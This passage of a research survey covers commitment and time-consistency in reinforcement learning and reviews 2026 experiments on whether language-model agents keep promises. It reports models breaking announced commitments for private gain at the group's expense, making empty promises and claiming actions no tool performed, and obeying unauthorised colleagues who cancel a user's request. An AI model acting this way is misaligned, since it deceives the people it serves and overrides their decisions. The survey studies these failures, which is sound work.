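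Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general algorithm that estimates the full slope from the returns of nearby policies and moves the policy uphill. They prove that it gets close to a performatively optimal policy with a reasonable amount of computation, provided that the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for randomness outweighs the strength of that response. They also assume that the agent visits every state reasonably often under any policy. The supplier violates this assumption because it never gets a signed contract if it always defaults, but this does no harm here because the slope of the return is positive everywhere.

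Comparing whole policies works only if the others respond to each policy before the trainer measures its return. If the trainer changes d from day to day but buyers go by the supplier's reputation over the past year, buyers will sign equally often at 0.6 and 0.4. The lower value will then look better, just as careful driving looked better when other drivers couldn't tell which day it was. Bell and colleagues mention another option, learning a function that predicts the return of any policy, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is. Aryal and colleagues avoid the problem for their infra-Bayesian agent by building the predictor's behaviour into its model.

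The trainer can also let the buyer react to what the supplier did earlier in the same episode. Suppose an episode consists of up to ten contracts with one buyer, who stops signing once the supplier defaults. The act of defaulting then causes the loss of the remaining contracts, so the standard estimator includes that loss.

Working backwards from the last contract gives the best policy. In the last contract, the supplier has no later contracts to lose and defaults if the cost is 150, so that contract is worth 48. In the ninth, shipping at 150 would lose 50 to preserve a contract worth 48, so the supplier defaults there too. The last two contracts together are worth 0.8 × (60 + 48) = 86.4, which is more than 50, so the supplier ships at either cost in the eighth contract and all earlier ones. If the episode has no fixed end, the earlier reputation calculation applies, and shipping every time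 is best if the trainer gives later contracts enough weight.

The two remedies produce different suppliers. Because buyers sign with suppliers that ship at 150, comparing whole policies can train a supplier to do so even in a single contract, when it has nothing further to gain. This supplier resembles a resolute agent. Reactions within an episode train a supplier that ships to protect later contracts, as an agent acting on its current beliefs would, and defaults when too few contracts remain. Both suppliers may deliver reliably for years, so a buyer could have trouble telling them apart until the relationship nears its end.

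### Training an agent's successive selves

A different problem arises when the objective changes as the agent learns. Suppose a supplier scores a plan by its average earnings minus one twentieth of their variance. A first order will earn 39 or lose 1, with equal probability. If the supplier takes that order, it learns the result and can then take a second, which will earn 16 or lose 8, also with equal probability.

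| Plan | Average | Variance | Score at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take neither order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take only the first | 19 | 400 | −1 |
| Take both | 23 | 544 | −4.2 |
| Take the second only after a loss on the first | 21 | 396 | 1.2 |

The last plan is best because a second order after a loss can bring the supplier's total closer to what it would have had after a gain. After a loss, however, the supplier no longer cares about the gap between those totals. The second order would add 4 to its average and 144 to its variance, which lowers its score by 3.2, so it refuses. A sophisticated supplier foresees this and takes neither order, because taking only the first scores −1.

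Lesmana and Pun train sophisticated policies by treating the agent at each date as a separate player who moves once. Let Q_t(x, u) be the score, as judged at time t in situation x, of taking action u now and then following the policy π. The policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

Q_t(x, π_t(x)) ≥ Q_t(x, u)

for every time, situation and action. No self can then do better by changing only its own move.

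Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, evaluates a policy from the last date to the first. In an ordinary problem, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows. That rule fails for the variance-averse supplier. If it takes only the first order, its later scores are 39 and −1, which average 19, but its score at the outset is −1. The algorithm therefore also keeps track of the expected final earnings from each situation. Here these are 39 after a gain, −1 after a loss and 19 at the outset. The variance between the two results is

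(39² + 1²)/2 − 19² = 400,

and one twentieth of that is the missing 20.

The algorithm also needs a new definition of improvement. Standard methods assume that better behaviour later can't make the whole policy worse. That assumption fails in the example, where refusing the second order after a loss raises the later score from −4.2 to −1 but lowers the score at the outset from 1.2 to −1. Lesmana and Pun therefore count a change as an improvement if it benefits the self that makes it, given what later selves will do. They prove that their algorithm keeps improving policies in this sense and ends at an equilibrium. They also develop two versions that learn from sampled experience, one similar to Q-learning and one that trains a policy alongside its estimated values, and apply them to an investor who dislikes variance.

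Hu and Zhou's procedure for turning a naive gambler into a sophisticated one reaches the same kind of equilibrium. They measure how inconsistent the gambler's preferences are by the number of rounds this takes, and find that gamblers who distort probabilities more need more rounds.

To train a precommitted supplier instead, the trainer can score whole policies by the criterion as it stood at the outset. For objectives that involve variance, the trainer can also use a technique that Lesmana and Pun trace to Li and Ng, which replaces the objective with an ordinary one that has the same best plan. In this example, the new objective is to minimise the expected squared distance between total earnings and 31. After a loss on the first order, refusing the second leaves a squared distance of 1,024, while accepting gives 256 or 1,600, an average of 928, so the supplier accepts. After a gain, refusing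 gives 64 and accepting averages 288, so it refuses. These choices match the original plan, so the supplier carries it out without being forced to.

The target is hard to find because it depends on the best plan. It equals that plan's average earnings, 21, plus 10, so the trainer has to search for it. Lesmana and Pun add that the technique is hard to extend to objectives that depend on the agent's current situation. Searching through every possible course of events works more generally but quickly takes too much computation. Sophisticated policies avoid these problems, which is a good reason to train them when the objective is complicated, even if a precommitted policy would score better at the outset.

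Subgame-perfect training doesn't help the supplier with the demanding buyer. As with backward induction, the supplier would default at 150, so it gets no contract.

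## Whether present language-model agents keep their commitments

Companies train language models to predict text and then to give responses that score well. Neither kind of training specifies what the agent should do when keeping a promise becomes disadvantageous, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it does.

Researchers also have to work out why a promise failed. A supplier that doesn't ship may have broken its promise to save money, forgotten the order, or promised a part it could never have made. It may also have had a good reason to change its plan, such as the buyer cancelling the order. Most recent experiments concern the first three cases. Few let the agent learn something new between promising and acting, which a test of time-consistency requires.

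### Breaking a promise for gain

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-round games. The prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's payout, and the action each player, including the model, had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. For groups of three to five players, the researchers asked each model five times about every distinct combination of announcements and took the most common answer.

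On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers assigned the announcements, so the departure rates don't measure how often models break promises they chose to make. In the Public Goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so each player ends up with the most tokens by contributing nothing. An agent that always contributed nothing would depart from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all departed at exactly that rate, as if they ignored the announcement. But they might never have offered any tokens if they had been free to choose their own announcements. Shi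 and colleagues expect that models that break assigned commitments would also break their own, which is plausible but untested here.

Some departures were also harmless. In the Weakest Link game, each player receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort. Suppose an agent has announced an effort of 2 and everyone else has announced 5. If it keeps to its announcement, it gets 2 and each of the others gets −4. If it raises its effort to 5, everyone gets 5. Shi and colleagues still count raising its effort as a lie. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of Weakest Link scenarios, and all of those departures benefited it without harming the group.

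Models broke their commitments 72.9% of the time on average when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. The second figure is the better estimate of how often these models break a promise for selfish gain, and it is still high.

A low departure rate isn't necessarily a sign of good faith either. Qwen3-30B never departed from its announcement in Public Goods. But in three-player Weakest Link it kept to its announcement in 97% of scenarios, including nearly all those where departing would have helped it and hurt nobody, so it may just have been repeating the number in the prompt.

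Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures by how far it acknowledged breaking an announcement. For most of the models tested, most departures got low ratings. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly maximise their payoff without reflection and rarely set out to deceive. The ratings are weak evidence of what the models took into account, because the models were prompted for only brief reasoning.

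The model reads the other players' announcements in the same prompt as its own announcement, so it never holds a plan that later information could disrupt. The announcements are new information only in the sense that, in the game's story, all players announce at once.

### Newcomb-like problems

An agent that acts on its current beliefs has no reason to honour an unenforced announcement in a game played once. It might do so if it treated its choice as evidence about what the other players would do, as an evidential decision theorist would.

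Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt gave a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the two players were. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth

b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1,

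and defecting is worth 0. An evidential agent that reasons like this cooperates when b is above one half. A causal agent always defects, because its choice doesn't affect the other player's.

With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often explaining that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten samples at 80% but never at 100%, a pattern that neither theory predicts.

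The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, and appeals to shared reasoning became more common as the score rose. But what the score measured made little difference, and some models responded even to random scores. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a reaction to the word "similar" in the prompt.

Kundu and colleagues also cite a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself made Kimi K2.6 call causal decision theory correct 3.4 times as often. This fits the theoretical result that standard training tends towards ratifiable policies, which in this game means defecting. The finding from Kimi concerns the model's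 stated opinion, though, and a model can endorse one theory and act on another.

Neither experiment shows whether a model would keep a costly promise. Once the buyer has signed, an evidential supplier has no more reason than a causal one to ship at 150. To test commitment, researchers would have to reveal the other player's move first and then check whether the model still cooperated.

### Promises that the agent cannot keep

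A chatbot that says it will remind someone tomorrow may be unable to, because many chatbots run only when the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. An empty promise is a mistake that can be identified when the agent makes it, without any later information.

The models received 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They had either no tools, a few basic ones, or basic tools plus one that made some promises possible to keep: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to a human. An answer failed if it contained an empty promise, claimed to have done something that no tool had done, or made a feasible promise without calling the tool that would fulfil it.

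With no tools and no information about how they ran, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, mainly because it more often declined or asked a question. But every model sometimes promised something feasible and then didn't call the tool needed to do it.

When Tang and colleagues told the open-weight models that they couldn't act between messages, failures fell by nearly half in settings where the request was impossible. Similar information changed nothing where a scheduler was available, because there the models failed by not using it. Instructions to call the right tool or say no removed most failures, but also made the models refuse more requests they could have fulfilled. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones removed more failures than the instructions did and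 led to fewer needless refusals.

These rates describe how models respond to such requests, not how often the problem arises. The researchers found almost no suitable requests in public chat logs and wrote about half of the set from templates. Their automatic checker somewhat overcounted failures relative to human judges, and it used GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore judged its own replies.

### News between the promise and the act

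*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. An assistant in a team's chat channel has promised one member, say Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Before the condition holds, another message arrives. Alice may cancel, a colleague or a manager may tell the assistant not to bother, or someone may report that Alice has cancelled or claim that the room is closed that day.

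Only Alice, someone she names, or someone the operator authorises can release the assistant from its promise. The assistant should drop the promise if Alice cancels, keep it if a colleague without authority cancels, ask Alice if it hears second-hand that she has cancelled, and check any claim that the task is impossible. An assistant that never dropped a promise, or always obeyed the latest message, would get some of these cases wrong.

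The researchers ran six models through 1,080 test episodes. Half of the episodes included a written policy on who may cancel, and the table gives percentages for the other half.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Carried it out after a valid release | Dropped it without asking when a colleague or bot cancelled | Resumed on a colleague's word after Alice had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
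| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 72 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

The first column is a baseline for forgetting. Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises about as often when nobody cancelled them as when someone without authority did, so it dropped them mostly because it forgot. The baseline also includes one task where the request left out the text of an announcement, and some models reasonably asked for the text instead of posting.

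Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B had the opposite problem. They often acknowledged a cancellation but still did the task when its condition came true a few turns later. They never disputed the cancellation, but they lost track of it while retaining the original promise.

The larger Qwen model rarely made that mistake. Instead, it dropped the promise after 89% of direct cancellations by a colleague, and gpt-6.1-sol did so after 83%. Both dropped it even more often when the manager cancelled. The last column of the table shows similar deference. After Alice had cancelled, most models resumed the task because someone else told them to, often before the condition held.

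With the written policy, the larger models mostly stopped obeying the wrong person, and gpt-6.1-sol handled 81% of cases correctly, up from 50%. The smaller models still acted on promises that Alice had cancelled, since a rule about who may cancel doesn't help a model that has lost track of the cancellation. Keeping a ledger of promises and their status stopped that error in four of the five models that used one. gpt-6-luna's accuracy was 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

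The claim that a task has become impossible comes closest to a good reason for revising a plan. Without the policy, gpt-6.1-sol used its checking tool after 65% of such claims and Qwen3.8-27B after 56%. The other four models did so after at most 35%. An agent that can't reliably check these claims will sometimes break commitments it should keep, or keep ones that no longer serve a purpose.

In this experiment, the news arrives at the right time, but none of it changes what the agent gives up by keeping its promise. The assistant gains nothing by not booking the room, so the experiment can't show whether agents break promises for gain. The researchers also wrote the promise for the models, in the same words each time.

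A more direct test could use the supply contract. The model would negotiate its own promise to deliver and only then learn the cost of delivering. If it defaulted at a cost of 150 but not at 40, it would be breaking its promise for gain. If it defaulted equally often at both costs, it would more likely be forgetting the promise. To test whether the model could revise its commitment for a good reason, some trials could have the buyer release it from the promise, or introduce an export ban that neither side had considered.

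### Commitments in a long story

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tests a model that receives news throughout the experiment. The model narrates an interactive story based on one of 100 film plots. The commitments are rules taken from the plot, for instance that a betrayal must come after an alliance or that the player must obtain some evidence. The model didn't make these commitments and has nothing to gain by breaking them. A second model plays a character who tries to rush the plot or contradict what has happened, and a third stops the run at the first confirmed conflict.

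GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but only 42% of its runs were still intact after 20 turns. A run can end without a broken commitment, so the other 58% did not necessarily all break one. GPT-5.2 contradicted an established fact in 40% of runs, ignored what the player did in 31%, and broke a plot rule in 24%. The other models broke a plot rule in 32% to 54% of runs.

A narrator can also stay consistent by advancing the plot slowly. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but got through about 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and got through 15%.

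Pressure from the player causes many of the broken rules. When GPT-4o-mini narrated for a cooperative player, the share of runs with a broken rule fell from 26% to 9%. Contradictions of fact fell only from 60% to 56%, so they seem to occur mostly because the model loses track of the story.

HiAgent, a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini, reduced broken rules from 26% to 4% with the hostile player. But the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the system's summaries leave out details of what the player just did. Keeping commitments more reliably but responding less to news would be a poor trade for an agent that sometimes ought to change its commitments.

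The benchmark can't measure that downside directly because its rules are fixed and breaking one always counts as a failure. It tests whether an agent stays consistent under pressure, but not whether a new event could justify changing the plan.

### Settling too early

Two studies of whether agents settle on a course too soon use "commitment" to mean something other than a promise. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses it to mean that repeated runs of an agent have reached similar internal states. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times, searching for evidence step by step, and compared the network's internal activity across runs at the same step.

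When the runs on a question looked more alike at the fourth step, the number of steps they took also tended to vary less (correlation −0.35). Much of this association arose because runs that had found similar text tended to have similar internal states and to behave alike. Controlling for the full text removed the association. It was also absent on the harder questions, where settling too early would presumably do the most damage.

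Similar internal states didn't mean the agent was right. The average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions it usually got right, and 0.93 on 21 questions where it mostly gave the same wrong answer. As Mehta and Datta acknowledge, their measure detects stable behaviour and can't show that the agent settled prematurely. To show that, one would have to give a settled agent evidence against its first reading and see whether it changed course.

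The agent was also told partway through to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its behaviour then varied 28% less than after a neutral instruction of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added instruction. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction to commit and 92% with no added instruction, so there was no sign that committing helped.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define commitment as the point in an agent's reasoning after which its preferred action stays the same. They studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. To see which move it favoured at each stage, they interrupted its reasoning and forced a choice. The agent typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move six times on average. When it announced its decision in writing, it had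 usually settled about 500 tokens (word fragments) earlier.

The rest of the reasoning may therefore have had little influence on the choice. But the whole grid was visible from the start and no new information arrived, so settling on a choice halfway through wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Acting against one's beliefs

The gap in the title of Okcu and colleagues is a separate measure. Let q be the agent's beliefs about its situation s, as a simple decoder reads them from its internal activity, and let v(s, a) be the value of taking action a there. If the agent takes action a*, its gap is

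max over a of E_q[v(s, a)] − E_q[v(s, a*)].

This is the interim expected loss from the chosen action, compared with the action that is best given the agent's own beliefs. For a supplier that must decide right after a warning and ships anyway, this loss is about 16.

Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the decoded beliefs became vaguer. The agent seems to have got better at using what it knew, without learning more about where it was. These numbers are rough because the researchers had to infer the values from the agent's choices, and the resulting model predicted only 45% of new choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

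In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap in games with hidden information, such as a form of poker. In most of their tests, the beliefs they decoded from three open-weight models were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked. Acting on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Telling the models what those beliefs were didn't consistently help, so part of the difficulty was turning beliefs into actions.

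The models also gave too much weight to the first and latest events, and over repeated rounds their beliefs drifted from what Bayes' rule requires. The no-conflict result assumes an agent that updates by conditionalisation and acts on its posterior. These models do neither reliably, so they could abandon a good plan even when nobody is responding to their policy.

Neither study involves a promise, so a gap in either suggests a fault in the agent or the measurement. In an agent that has made a promise, a gap could instead be a sign of commitment. A supplier that ships at 150 because it promised to gives up 50 compared with the best action on its current beliefs. So does a supplier that ships because it failed to use what it knew about the cost. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving each the same decision without a promise, since only the supplier that was keeping its word would then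 stop shipping.
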